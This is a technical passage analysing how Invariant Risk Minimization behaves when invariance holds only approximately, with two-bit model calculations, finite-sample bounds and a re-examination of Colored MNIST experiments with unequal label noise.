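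ERM barely changes under these shifts. At a gap of 0.05, its outputs stay within 0.004 of (0.889, −0.308) in either case, and its test loss, already poor without a gap, stays near 0.985. Linear-constraint IRM has a lower test loss than ERM at every gap in the table, although it loses much of its original advantage.

### Why a gap of 0.01 matters

The sensitivity is easier to understand if the predictor is written as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, so that a = w₁ + w₂ and b = w₁ − w₂. If the predictor uses shape alone, its best scale is 1 − 2η, which differs between the environments. To satisfy both constraints, the method has to offset this difference with colour, the only other feature that changes. When the colour gap is small, each unit of colour weight provides only a small offset, so the method needs a lot of colour. For a small shape-noise gap, solving the two equations gives approximately

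|w₂| ≈ |η₁ − η₂| / |p₁ − p₂|

The factor in front of this ratio depends on η and equals 1 at η = 0.25. The colour gap is 0.1, so a shape-noise gap of 0.01 requires a colour weight of about 0.1, compared with a shape weight of 0.5. The solution in this model therefore changes continuously with the shift, and for small shifts the colour weight is about ten times the shape-noise gap.

The sign of w₂, the colour weight, explains the effect of the ordering. If shape and colour are both more informative in the same environment, their changes can offset each other only if w₂ is negative. But colour is positively correlated with the label in training, so a negative weight subtracts useful signal. The mean of f·Y falls, and the mean of f² must fall too, so the outputs shrink. If shape is more informative in the environment where colour is less informative, a positive w₂ provides the offset and also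 improves the training fit, so the outputs can remain large.

At a gap of 1/14, the correlation between shape and label is 0.43 in one environment and 0.57 in the other, while the correlation between colour and label is 0.6 and 0.8. Both correlations in the first environment are 0.75 times those in the second. IRM can identify the causal feature only by its stability, and here the two features are equally unstable. At larger gaps, the weight on shape becomes negative and the weight on colour positive. If the average p stays at 0.15 and the colour gap doubles to 0.2, the zero point also doubles, to about 0.143. Whether a shift in the causal relationship is "slight" therefore depends on how much the spurious relationship varies.

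A small colour gap makes colour harder to rule out for a second reason. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that if the training environments are very similar, a representation that relies on spurious features and has a low enough training loss can satisfy a slightly relaxed version of the IRMv1 constraint. Collecting environments in which the spurious feature varies widely helps with both problems.

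### Confidence and accuracy

The predictor's decisions are much less sensitive than its outputs. They follow shape as long as a and b are both positive, however small. This holds up to a gap of 0.071 in the first ordering and about 0.148 in the second, and until then test accuracy stays at 75%, compared with 10% for ERM. Just past 0.071 in the first ordering, accuracy drops to 25% because the negative weight on shape makes the decisions the opposite of what shape indicates. In the second ordering, b becomes negative at about 0.148, the decisions follow colour, and accuracy drops to 10%.

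The same exact solution appears to change gradually or abruptly depending on the measure. Its outputs change steeply from the start, but its accuracy stays constant until it suddenly collapses. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* notes that in Colored MNIST with exact invariance, accuracy is identical for all linear predictors with a positive shape weight larger in size than the colour weight, and it recommends reporting the loss as well. A trained network's accuracy would probably drop less sharply, since training noise matters more when the outputs are close to zero. The experiment by Choe and colleagues with unequal label noise tests this.

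These thresholds depend somewhat on the restriction to odd predictors. In the second ordering, the odd solution remains the best even if the representation may treat the two labels differently. In the first, a predictor that treats them differently has a slightly lower training loss once the gap exceeds about 0.004. At a gap of 0.02, its average training loss is 0.455, compared with 0.459 for the odd solution. It outputs about 0.41 when both bits are +1 but almost exactly zero when both are −1, or the mirror image of this. Its decisions therefore stop following shape well before the gap reaches 1/14 (about 0.071). Its outputs also shrink to zero at 1/14, so the loss of confidence does not depend on the restriction.

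### Constraints on the covariance instead

Some later methods replace the IRM constraint with a simpler one. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* requires the mean of f·Y to be the same in every environment. Jin and colleagues penalise differences across environments in the covariance between output and label, which is equivalent when the labels are balanced. Under exact invariance, only predictors with w₂ = 0 satisfy this condition, so it avoids the failure at η = 0.1.

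When η differs, the condition becomes w₂/w₁ = ±|η₁ − η₂|/|p₁ − p₂|. By the author's calculation, colour's share for small gaps in η is about half what it is under linear-constraint IRM. If shape is noisier where colour is weaker, a gap of 0.02 gives (0.32, 0.48) instead of (0.21, 0.41), but the predictor still reaches zero at 1/14. In the other ordering, colour becomes dominant at a gap of 0.1, earlier than under linear-constraint IRM. The simpler constraint therefore helps at small gaps, but its solution still depends on the colour gap.

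Jin and colleagues motivate their penalty with a different kind of shift, adding Gaussian noise to both observed bits in the η = 0.1 model. The noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one environment and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other. It is independent of the label, so it leaves the covariance unchanged, and their method still recovers the shape-only predictor. IRMv1 relies more on colour over a wide range of large λ, then jumps to the zero predictor when λ exceeds about 2^25.3. Jin and colleagues conclude that zero is the only solution at infinite penalty.

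That conclusion seems wrong, because their two ellipses must cross a second time. The second crossing is, by the author's calculation, at weights of about 0.42 on shape and 0.46 on colour, where the average training loss is 0.21, well below the zero predictor's 0.5. The final jump is probably a numerical artefact of the enormous penalty. The increased reliance on colour before the jump agrees with the exact solution, so unequal measurement noise can make IRM favour colour even when the label noise is the same in every environment.

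### Unrestricted IRM and additional environments

Unrestricted IRM is safer under exact invariance and more fragile without it. A representation of the two bits can only group the four possible inputs, so Kamath and colleagues can check every possibility by listing the expected label for all fifteen non-empty groups. They find that five of these expected labels do not depend on p. Two belong to the groups with shape +1 and shape −1, and are 1 − 2η and 2η − 1 respectively. The other three are zero, and belong to the inputs where the bits agree, the inputs where they conflict, and all four inputs together.

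If η is the same everywhere, the first two groups give the shape-only predictor, and IRM chooses it. If η differs at all, those groups are no longer invariant, and the other three give only the zero predictor. The exceptions are isolated coincidences, such as the gap of about 0.148 at which the linear version switches to relying on colour. At that gap, when the two bits agree, they happen to provide equally strong evidence in both environments.

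The weaker classifier thus causes both the failure at η = 0.1 and the continuous behaviour at η = 0.25. A single linear multiplier can't detect errors that cancel, so a colour-reliant predictor passes in the first case and an approximately causal one passes in the second. A more powerful classifier fixes the failure at η = 0.1, but if its constraint is exact, a slight shift eliminates the predictor completely.

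The continuity of the linear version also depends on having only two environments, because three ellipses through the origin generally share no other point. Kamath and colleagues give an example with η = 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and p = 0.105, 0.195 and 0.302, chosen to imitate sampling error, in which linear-constraint IRM finds only the zero predictor. The shape noise η differs by at most 0.01 between these environments, a gap that still left a usable predictor when there were two. Additional environments can therefore make approximate invariance harder to exploit, as they do for ICP.

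Training may also miss the exact solution. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) finds that in the two-bit problem, the IRMv1 objective often increases along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. In the experiments of *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, training with a penalty weight of 10,000 on the original Colored MNIST gave an average loss of 0.69 in both training and test, the same as a predictor that always gives even odds. The shape noise was equal in all environments, so a shift in the causal relationship cannot explain this result.

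## Approximately satisfied constraints and sampling error

Even if the relationship between shape and label is exactly the same in every environment, it will not look the same in a finite dataset. Suppose two environments each have a flip rate of 25% and supply 7,500 images. The observed flip rate in each has a standard error of 0.005, so the two observed rates will typically differ by about 0.007. A learner cannot tell this sampling difference from a real difference in flip rates of the same size, so tolerance of small shifts matters even where IRM's central assumption is true.

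The damage is small with two environments, but not with three. In the two-bit model of shape and colour, linear-constraint IRM would offset a gap of 0.007 by giving colour a weight of about 0.07, against 0.5 for shape. The colour weight shrinks as the sample grows.

### Hard constraints on finite samples

Kamath and colleagues constructed the three-environment example in which linear-constraint IRM finds only the zero predictor by slightly perturbing an exactly invariant example. In the unperturbed example, η = 0.25 and p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and both unrestricted and linear-constraint IRM find the shape-only predictor.

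The constraint requires the mean of f² to equal the mean of f·Y. For the predictor f = 0.5·X₁, the mean of f² is always 0.25, while the mean of f·Y is half the observed correlation between shape and label. At the perturbed flip rates of 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, the mean of f·Y is 0.255, 0.245 and 0.249. The two means therefore differ by at most 0.005, but a hard constraint excludes a predictor for any difference. No other nonzero predictor satisfies all three equations either.

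Unrestricted IRM can have no solution. Even a constant representation satisfies the IRM constraint only if the average label is the same in every environment, which almost never happens in a sample. Kamath and colleagues therefore expect the set of invariant predictors to become empty.

Photographs create the opposite problem, because no two are identical. If the representation keeps the whole image, the environments share no feature values. A classifier that memorises every label is then optimal in all of them, so the unrestricted constraint excludes nothing. A hard constraint on a finite sample can therefore be impossible to satisfy or have no effect, depending on how often feature values repeat.

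IRMv1 with a fixed λ should cope better, since it only penalises violations of the constraint. Kamath and colleagues find that its solutions on the exact and perturbed environments are similar for small λ, but as λ grows, the perturbed solution abruptly becomes the zero predictor. The author calculates that this happens at a λ of about 10,000.

However, the abruptness seems to depend on restricting the predictors to odd functions, as Kamath and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper when they solve IRMv1 by listing its stationary points. Without that restriction, the author's calculation gives no jump. The objective then depends on only four numbers: the odd part of the output when the bits agree, the odd part when they conflict, and the mean squared output in each case. It is convex in those numbers, so its minimiser moves continuously as λ changes. The solution starts to treat the two labels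 differently at a λ of about 800. Near 8,000 it outputs about 0.68 when both bits are +1 and almost zero when both are −1, or the mirror image of this. Just above 9,000 it starts to get the weaker case wrong, and it shrinks towards zero as λ increases further. The failure still occurs, but a user who raised λ slowly could notice it developing.

The order in which λ and the number of examples per environment, n, go to infinity also matters. If the dataset is fixed and λ grows, IRMv1 probably approaches the useless hard-constraint solution. If λ is fixed and n grows, it approaches the solution for the true distributions. Kamath and colleagues suggest letting both grow, with λ increasing at an appropriate rate. Sampling error in the gradient is of order 1/√n and the penalty squares it, so the spurious penalty on the causal predictor is of order λ/n. If λ grows more slowly than n, for example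 like √n, this term stays small while the penalty still approaches the hard constraint.

### Relaxing the constraint to a tolerance

Another approach is to accept any predictor whose violation is below a chosen tolerance ε. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, gives the first finite-sample analysis of this version of IRM. Let R(Φ) be the average loss over the training environments, and let R′(Φ) be the average squared gradient from IRMv1's penalty, both weighted by each environment's share of the data. The relaxed problem is

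minimise over Φ: R(Φ)

subject to: R′(Φ) ≤ ε

In practice the learner replaces R and R′ by estimates from the sample D. The first result asks when this substitution is safe. Let H be a finite set of candidate predictors, let L and L′ be bounds on the loss and its gradient, and let α be the acceptable probability of failure. The theorem requires

|D| > max(16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/α)

Every solution from the sample then truly satisfies R′ ≤ ε, and its loss is within ν of the best available. The quantity κ is the smallest distance between ε and any candidate's penalty. It appears because every candidate's estimated penalty has to fall on the correct side of ε, which takes a lot of data if some candidate's penalty is very close to ε.

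This first theorem doesn't assume that any feature is invariant. It guarantees that the sample and population problems have similar solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

The second result addresses that question for linear regression, under much stronger assumptions. The label is a fixed linear function of the causal features plus independent noise of constant variance, with the same coefficients in every environment. A linear map can recover the causal features from the inputs, and the candidate set contains the correct invariant predictor Φ*. If

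|D| > (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/α)

then, with probability at least 1 − α, every solution to the sample problem with tolerance ε/2 satisfies ‖Φ − Φ*‖² ≤ ε. The distance from the invariant predictor is therefore at most √ε. Halving this distance means dividing ε by four, which multiplies the required sample by 16. With L′ = 1, a million candidates and α = 0.05, a distance of 0.1 requires about 2.8 million examples. This is a worst-case bound, and real problems may need far fewer.

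The theorem depends heavily on two of its assumptions. One requires every candidate's squared norm to exceed some positive number, which excludes the zero predictor. Linear-constraint IRM collapsed to the zero predictor in the perturbed two-bit example, so the theorem does not cover this kind of failure.

The other assumption requires the environments to be diverse. For a candidate Φ = Φ* + x, the gradient in environment e is 2Φᵀ(Σₑx − cₑ), where Σₑ is the matrix E[XXᵀ] and cₑ is the vector of covariances between the inputs and the noise. If the vectors Σₑx − cₑ point in enough different directions, no nonzero Φ can be nearly perpendicular to all of them, so every candidate far from Φ* has a large penalty. This needs at least as many environments as there are inputs. Ahuja and colleagues require a fixed margin of diversity for every x with ‖x‖² ≥ ε. But the noise is independent of the causal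 features, so in some directions cₑ contributes nothing and the vectors shrink along with x. By the author's calculation, the assumption must fail for any fixed set of environments once ε is small enough. The bound therefore describes moderate tolerances and does not establish that the error vanishes with more data from the same environments. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in an earlier proof of this result, but according to the erratum, the main findings survive the correction.

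Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST with different amounts of data. They split the training images equally between the two environments and kept the original noise settings, so the lowest possible error without colour is 25%.

| Training images | ERM test error | IRM test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% |
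| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% |

IRM has no real advantage up to 5,000 images and does worse than chance at 10,000, although the relationship between shape and label is exactly the same in every environment. The more likely cause is memorisation. A network that fits every training label has almost no loss and almost no gradient, so the penalty has almost no effect. Random differences in the observed flip rate cannot explain the result, because with 2,500 images per environment they would typically be about 0.012. That calls for a colour weight of roughly 0.12, which is too small to change any decision. The networks also didn't collapse to the zero predictor, whose error would be near 50%.

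### What a tolerance lets in

Ahuja and colleagues loosen the constraint but keep the data exactly invariant. When the data are only approximately invariant, the tolerance must be large enough to admit the causal predictor and small enough to exclude the spurious ones. The two-bit model shows how wide this range of tolerances is. The calculations below are the author's own and use half the squared error as the loss.

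Under exact invariance at η = 0.25, a small tolerance ε on the average squared gradient admits colour weights up to about

2√ε / |p₁ − p₂|

The √ε scaling matches the theorem's rate, and the colour gap sets the constant. With a colour gap of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.0001 permits a colour weight of about 0.2. Colour helps in training, so minimising the training loss will give it that weight.

Suppose the flip rates differ by a shape-noise gap g. The shape-only predictor then has an average squared gradient of g²/4, so relaxed IRM admits it only if ε is at least g²/4. When ε equals g²/4, the outcome depends on which environment has the noisier shape. If it is the one with weaker colour, relaxed IRM recovers the shape-only predictor, while the hard constraint would have shrunk that predictor's outputs. If it is the one with stronger colour, relaxed IRM uses about twice as much colour as the hard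 constraint would, with a colour weight of about 0.2 at a gap of 0.01.

Kamath and colleagues propose relaxing unrestricted IRM to accept a classifier whose loss in each environment is within ε of the best possible loss given the representation. They leave open how to implement this. At a shape-noise gap of 0.05 with the usual colour settings, the relaxation admits the shape-only predictor once ε reaches 0.00125. It also admits the ERM predictor, and so reduces to ERM, once ε reaches 0.0036 or 0.0096, depending on which environment has the noisier shape. The usable range of ε is narrow, and finding it requires knowing how much the causal relationship varies.

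Validation is the usual substitute for this knowledge. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) states invariance as an exact constraint, then for finite samples replaces it with a penalty whose weight λ is chosen by cross-validation over the training environments. This is practical, but a held-out training environment poorly represents one in which the spurious relationship reverses. If colour predicts the label in every training environment, validation will favour a λ that lets the model use colour. In a related test on the original Colored MNIST, Kamath and colleagues trained many networks with random settings and picked the one with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments. Its test loss was notably worse than that of always predicting zero.

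### A tiny penalty without invariance

The linear theorem relies on a linear predictor behaving the same way everywhere, which a neural network need not do. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) construct a predictor that has almost no IRMv1 penalty and matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behaves like the ERM predictor in a distant environment. They assume infinite data and exactly invariant causal features, so neither sampling error nor a shift in the causal relationship contributes to the failure.

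In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The causal features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment. The d spurious features are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. In the simplified version of the theorem, each spurious feature has noise variance 1. The input x may be any function of these features that loses no information.

The construction starts by drawing a ball around μₑ and another around −μₑ for each training environment, with radius √(ρd) for some ρ slightly above 1. In high dimensions, almost every point of a Gaussian lies at a distance close to √d from the centre, so the balls contain nearly all the training data. The fraction left outside is at most

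exp(−d · min(ρ − 1, (ρ − 1)²) / 8)

The representation always outputs the causal features, but it replaces the spurious ones with zeros inside the balls and keeps them outside. The classifier on top uses the correct weights for the causal features and ERM's weights for the spurious ones. The result is therefore the ideal invariant predictor inside the balls, where the spurious features' weights multiply zeros, and ERM outside them.

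Only the points outside the balls contribute to the gradient. If they make up a fraction q of the training data, the gradient is roughly proportional to q and the penalty to q². With d = 1,000 and ρ = 1.5, q is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A sample of any realistic size would contain no such points, so the constructed predictor would have the same loss and penalty as the ideal one.

In a new environment, almost every point can fall outside the balls. Suppose that the new mean is at a distance of 30 from all the old centres, an average shift of just under one standard deviation per spurious feature. Squared distances from test points to an old centre are then around 30² + 1,000 = 1,900, while the ball's squared radius is 1,500. The predictor therefore uses ERM's weights on nearly every test point. The published theorem requires a distance above 39 in this example, but this rough calculation suggests that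 the condition is stricter than necessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, and ERM's weights predict reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%, less a small correction for test points inside the balls.

A larger λ does not solve the problem. ERM's weights lower the training loss by an amount proportional to q, while the penalty adds only about λq², so the constructed predictor has a lower objective than the ideal one unless λ is of the order of 1/q, which is extremely large here. Other penalties have the same problem. If the penalty is the variance of the error rate across environments, as in a version of V-REx, the constructed predictor's penalty is at most q²/4, because its error rate can vary only on the fraction q.

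The theorem shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training finds one. The objective values of the two predictors differ by an amount about as small as q, so the architecture and the starting point will determine which one training finds. To match the theorem's predictor exactly, a network would have to learn a sharp switch at the edge of the training data, which seems unlikely. But it is quite plausible that a network would ignore a spurious feature only where there were training examples and respond to it elsewhere.

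The result also depends on poor overlap between environments, which Kamath and colleagues observe lets the representation memorise the training environments. The construction needs a region of spurious feature values that is nearly empty in training and heavily populated at test. Colored MNIST has no such region, since red and green digits of both classes occur in every environment, and the reversal at test changes only their frequencies. Such a region may well appear when a hospital buys a new type of scanner.

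### Nearly invariant data and nearly satisfied constraints

Approximate invariance is a property of the data, while the penalty measures how far a particular predictor is from satisfying the constraint on the training environments. When the data are approximately invariant, the causal predictor has a small penalty. But a small penalty does not imply approximate invariance, because the zero predictor, a network that has memorised its labels and the predictor built by Rosenfeld and colleagues also have small penalties.

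What a satisfied constraint implies also depends on the loss. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the IRM constraint on a classifier guarantees agreement across environments only on where the label's probability crosses one half, whereas true invariance requires agreement at every level of probability. In Colored MNIST, shape meets this weaker requirement despite small shifts in its noise, but colour meets it too, since the best decision from colour is the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. Cross-entropy and squared error depend on the exact probability, so constraints based on them can rule out colour, but small changes in shape noise also violate those constraints.

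The size of the gradient can also mislead. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) defines a representation as approximately invariant if the gradient is close to zero, because exact invariance is too much to hope for in a finite sample, and studies how any such representation generalises. It also notes that multiplying the representation by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged. Making the representation a thousand times smaller in this way shrinks the gradient with respect to the classifier's weights by the same factor. A tolerance on the gradient therefore means little unless something fixes the scale, as IRMv1 does by setting its multiplier to 1.

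Whether a predictor that is invariant in training stays invariant in new environments depends on how the environments are related. Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments indexed by a parameter θ. If the distributions change continuously with θ, but not necessarily analytically, a predictor can be exactly invariant for every θ between 0 and 1/4 and lose its invariance beyond that. A change is analytic if a power series describes it around each point. If the distributions change analytically and there are finitely many possible inputs, almost any two training environments are enough to determine which predictors satisfy unrestricted IRM across the whole family.

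That guarantee requires exact invariance, and no approximate version of it holds without further limits on the family. For example, if a predictor's violation grows like the analytic function θ²⁰, it is below 10⁻¹² for every θ up to 1/4, far too small to detect in any dataset, but reaches 1 at θ = 1.

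## The Colored MNIST experiment with unequal label noise

Choe and colleagues tested the prediction by Arjovsky and colleagues that IRM returns an approximately invariant solution when the data are approximately invariant. They trained networks for a few hundred steps on the two training environments of Colored MNIST, where the colour disagrees with the label with probability 0.2 and 0.1. They gave the environments different rates of label noise so that the causal relationship also differed between them.

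The flip rates η₁ and η₂ always averaged 0.25, which was also the rate in the test environment. The shape-noise gap |η₁ − η₂| ran from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01. At a gap of 0.5, shape determines the label completely in one environment and gives no information about it in the other. The correlation between colour and label reversed at test, as in the original task. At every gap, networks were trained with both ERM and IRMv1, and the accuracies were averaged over ten trials.

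Each network took 14 × 14 pixel images and had about 167,000 parameters in three layers, with 256 units in each of the two hidden layers. Training lasted 500 steps. The penalty weight λ was 1 for the first 100 steps and 10,000 after that, so training began much like ERM. These settings follow the original IRM code, which Arjovsky and colleagues wrote for equal label noise.

### Test accuracy as the shape-noise gap grows

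With no gap in label noise between environments, IRMv1 reached 66.2% test accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 70.4% at a gap of 0.05, then dropped close to 50% at 0.1. It kept falling almost smoothly at larger gaps until it matched ERM, which relied on colour at every gap.

Choe and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 gives more weight to whichever feature is more invariant, "in a nearly smooth manner". They offer two explanations for why accuracy reaches chance exactly where the shape-noise gap equals the colour gap of 0.1. The network may discard both features because they are equally unstable, or it may weigh them equally, so that they cancel at test time. Either way, they find it interesting that IRMv1 does not favour colour at that point, even though colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

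The second explanation predicts a test accuracy slightly below 50%. By the author's calculation, a network that gives shape and colour equal weight, and guesses when they conflict, would be right 42.5% of the time at test and 80% of the time in training. A network that discards both features would be right only 50% of the time in training. Training accuracy could therefore distinguish the two explanations. Choe and colleagues plot it but do not use it for this purpose.

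Perhaps no individual network does either of these things. Suppose that six of the ten networks follow shape and score 70%, while the other four follow colour and score 20%. Their average is 50%. If more networks switched to colour as the gap grew, the average would fall smoothly even though each network failed abruptly. This mixture would have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, far more than the one or two points usual for IRMv1 on this task. The published plot has error bars, but the discussion of the 50% point concerns only the mean. The difference between a gradual decline and a growing risk of sudden failure matters a great deal to someone who plans to train and deploy a single model.

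### How much the colour has to vary

In a companion experiment, Choe and colleagues kept the shape noise equal and varied the colour gap instead. They set p₁ = 0.2 + gap/2 and p₂ = 0.2 − gap/2, so colour still predicted the label better than shape on average. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the gap was above zero, but it needed a gap of at least 0.05 to beat chance. As the gap widened further, IRMv1's accuracy rose steadily towards 70.6%, the accuracy of a network trained without colour.

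This gives a rough scale for a "slight" shift. A shape-noise gap of 0.05 did no visible harm when the colour gap was 0.1. If chance accuracy always occurs where the two gaps are equal, the same shape-noise gap would reduce accuracy to chance when the colour gap is 0.05, though IRMv1 only just beats chance there even without a shift. This is an extrapolation, because Choe and colleagues never varied the two gaps together. The two curves also can't simply be combined, because the average value of p is 0.15 for the shape-noise curve and 0.2 for the colour curve.

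In text, the difference in shortcut strength between training environments may not need to be as large as the colour gap in Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues also varied this difference, using two training environments, and found that even a minimal one often let IRM start to discard the shortcut, and that test accuracy tended to rise as the difference widened. But they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Such a model has few ways to memorise its training data, which may make small differences easier to exploit.

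IRMv1's accuracy also depends on more than the size of the colour gap. In another experiment, Choe and colleagues weakened the correlation between colour and label by setting p to 0.45 and 0.35, which keeps the gap at 0.1. IRMv1 then scored 71.6%, the same as the greyscale network, compared with 67.6% in a run of the standard setting. Part of the improvement probably comes from colour being a weaker predictor of the label, since ERM's accuracy also rose, to 61.6%. But the correlation also varies more in relative terms, from 0.1 in one environment to 0.3 in the other, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 in the standard setting.

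That difference could be used to test the claim that IRMv1 favours the more invariant feature. The claim needs a common scale for comparing the instability of the two features. If instability is measured by the difference in flip rate, the features tie at a shape-noise gap of 0.1 in both settings. If it is measured by the relative change in correlation, which determines where the two-bit solution reaches zero, they tie at 0.071 with the standard colours and 0.25 with the weakened ones. Repeating the shape-noise curve with the weakened colours would show which scale is right. The chance accuracy at a gap of 0.1 supports flip rates, but it comes from only one colour setting.

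### Whether the rise at 0.05 is real

IRM's accuracy rises by 4.2 percentage points when its assumption is slightly violated, which is odd. Random variation between training runs probably does not explain the rise. In a separate table, Choe and colleagues report 67.6% for the standard setting, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over ten trials. If that spread applies at both gaps, the difference between two ten-trial averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the rise is about seven standard errors. It is nearly four standard errors if we use the larger standard deviation of 2.5 points that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the original experiment.

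These figures may overstate the effect. Choe and colleagues give two averages for the standard setting, 66.2% and 67.6%, which differ by 1.4 points, more than expected from a standard error of 0.6. They also chose 0.05 from a curve of 51 points, and a result chosen because it looks good tends to be partly due to chance.

A later experiment provides a better comparison. Jin and colleagues trained IRMv1 100 times on the original Colored MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Test accuracy averaged 67.5% and ranged from 63.3% to 70.1%. The average of ten runs at a shape-noise gap of 0.05 was therefore higher than the best of 100 runs without a gap. Jin and colleagues recorded only test accuracies below the corresponding training accuracy, which could have excluded some high scores, but the rise in accuracy is probably real.

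If it is, the two-bit model suggests a cause. When shape is noisier in the environment where colour is weaker, the exact solution for a small gap puts a negative weight on colour. A small negative weight doesn't affect the prediction for a clearly written digit, but it can tip the prediction for an ambiguous one against the colour, and going against the colour is right 90% of the time at test. A network trained with equal label noise probably also keeps a slight positive reliance on colour, which would explain why it scores several points below a greyscale network. A shape-noise gap could cancel that reliance. On this account, the improvement is an accident of the ordering of the environments and a test in which the colour reverses, and it would not carry over to a test environment that resembles the training data.

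### Comparison with the two-bit model

The exact solutions depend on which environment had the noisier labels, but Choe and colleagues do not report this. If they defined η₁ and η₂ as they defined p₁ and p₂ in the colour experiment, adding half the gap to the first environment and subtracting it from the second, shape was noisier where colour was weaker. The rise in test accuracy at 0.05 also suggests this ordering, because with the opposite one the exact solution leans towards colour even at small gaps, and accuracy should fall.

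The table compares the measured accuracies with the author's calculations for the two-bit model. As before, the calculations use linear-constraint IRM and odd predictors.

| Shape-noise gap | IRMv1, measured | Two-bit model, shape noisier where colour is weaker | Two-bit model, shape noisier where colour is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 70.4% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.10 | about 50% | 25% | 75% |
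| 0.20 | below chance, falling towards ERM | 10% | 10% |

The model and the experiment agree on the broad pattern, in which decisions follow shape when the gap is small and colour when it is large. However, the measured curve crosses chance at a gap of 0.1, while the model's decisions change at about 0.071 or 0.148, depending on the ordering. Training noise would smooth out the model's steps, but if shape was noisier where colour was weaker, smoothing alone would put the crossing nearer 0.07 than 0.1.

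The training schedule is a more likely explanation for the discrepancy than imperfect digit recognition. The network has 400 steps under the full penalty to move away from a solution that relies on colour, and may not reach the exact solution at any gap. Misreading some digits weakens the correlation between shape and label by the same factor in both environments, so the ratio of the two correlations does not change and the zero point stays at 0.071.

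The ordering alone could explain the 50%. At a gap of 0.1, the predicted accuracy is 25% under one ordering and 75% under the other, so an average over equal numbers of each would be 50% even though no single network would be at chance. Nothing in the paper suggests that Choe and colleagues mixed the orderings, but the example shows that an accuracy of 50% is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

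### Confidence and the choice of test environment

Test accuracy also cannot show a loss of confidence. If shape is noisier in the environment where colour is weaker, the two-bit solution at a gap of 0.05 is still right 75% of the time. However, it gives the label indicated by shape a probability of only 52% when the colour agrees and 57% when it disagrees. Such a model would be almost no use to someone who needs to know how likely a label is, such as a doctor making a diagnosis.

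Something similar may have happened in the trained networks. A predictor that uses only shape, with the compromise log-odds of 1.10, has an average cross-entropy of 0.562, compared with 0.693 for one that always gives even odds. With λ at 10,000, by the author's calculation, the penalty on this predictor outweighs that reduction before the shape-noise gap reaches 0.01. At a gap of 0.05, a confident shape-only predictor therefore has a much higher objective than one that always gives even odds. The networks that scored 70.4% must have had very low confidence, offset the difference in shape noise with some use of colour, or stopped well short of the objective's global minimum.

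Measuring the loss would help distinguish these cases, as would plotting the actual probability of label 1 against the network's output, which Arjovsky and colleagues did for the original task. An approximately invariant predictor should have nearly the same curve in each environment. Choe and colleagues report neither the loss nor this plot for unequal noise. The accuracies alone support the claim that IRMv1's decisions still mostly follow shape when the shift is small, but not their stronger conclusion that it learns "an approximately invariant predictor."

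The single test environment is another weakness. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, evaluated networks trained on the standard Colored MNIST in 19 test environments, with p from 0.05 to 0.95. One variant of IRM came first among three methods at the usual p = 0.9 and last when p was below 0.4. They argue that a single test environment can give a false sense of invariance, even if it differs greatly from the training data. They also report the difference between each method's best and worst accuracy across the 19 environments. This difference was 0.3 points for a network trained on greyscale images, 3.4 for IRMv1 and 90.7 for ERM.

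The same procedure would show whether the improvement at a shape-noise gap of 0.05 comes from greater invariance. A network that had learned to ignore colour would be about equally accurate at every p. If the network had instead learned to go slightly against the colour, it would do better at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.1, and the 70.4% would overstate its invariance.

The shape noise at test is also favourable because it always lies halfway between the two training values, so the networks have to extrapolate for colour but only interpolate for shape. A new environment could easily have a flip rate outside the training range, particularly if there are only two training environments. This would change the accuracy ranking of the methods little, because a noisier test set lowers the maximum accuracy of every predictor that relies on shape. It would affect the loss more, since a network fitted to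 flip rates between 0.225 and 0.275 would be overconfident at a rate of 0.35.

### One penalty weight and one network

Choe and colleagues traced the shape-noise curve for a single value of λ. In the one-feature regression, raising λ a hundredfold cuts the shift that the global solution can tolerate to a tenth of its size, so the curve might look quite different at λ = 100 or λ = 1,000,000. When Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as a shortcut for predicting sentiment, λ = 10 gave a test accuracy of 74.5%, slightly above ERM's 73.9%. Raising λ to 100 made the model much less sensitive to misleading names, but accuracy fell to 70.4%. The names may carry some real information about sentiment that the language model learned in earlier training, and a stronger penalty would suppress that too. Although this result is not a shape-noise gap, it illustrates how raising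 λ can remove a useful signal along with a spurious one.

Choe and colleagues searched over λ in only one experiment, which used sentences from film reviews. They flipped 25% of the sentiment labels in every environment and added a full stop or an exclamation mark that usually matched the label in training but contradicted it at test. IRMv1 scored 61.4% on the reversed test set, compared with 30.4% for ERM and 61.5% for a model trained on unaltered data. But they chose λ and the other settings to maximize the lowest accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed punctuation. Someone who did not know how the punctuation would change could not choose settings this way, so the result is closer to the best IRMv1 can do than to what a user should expect.

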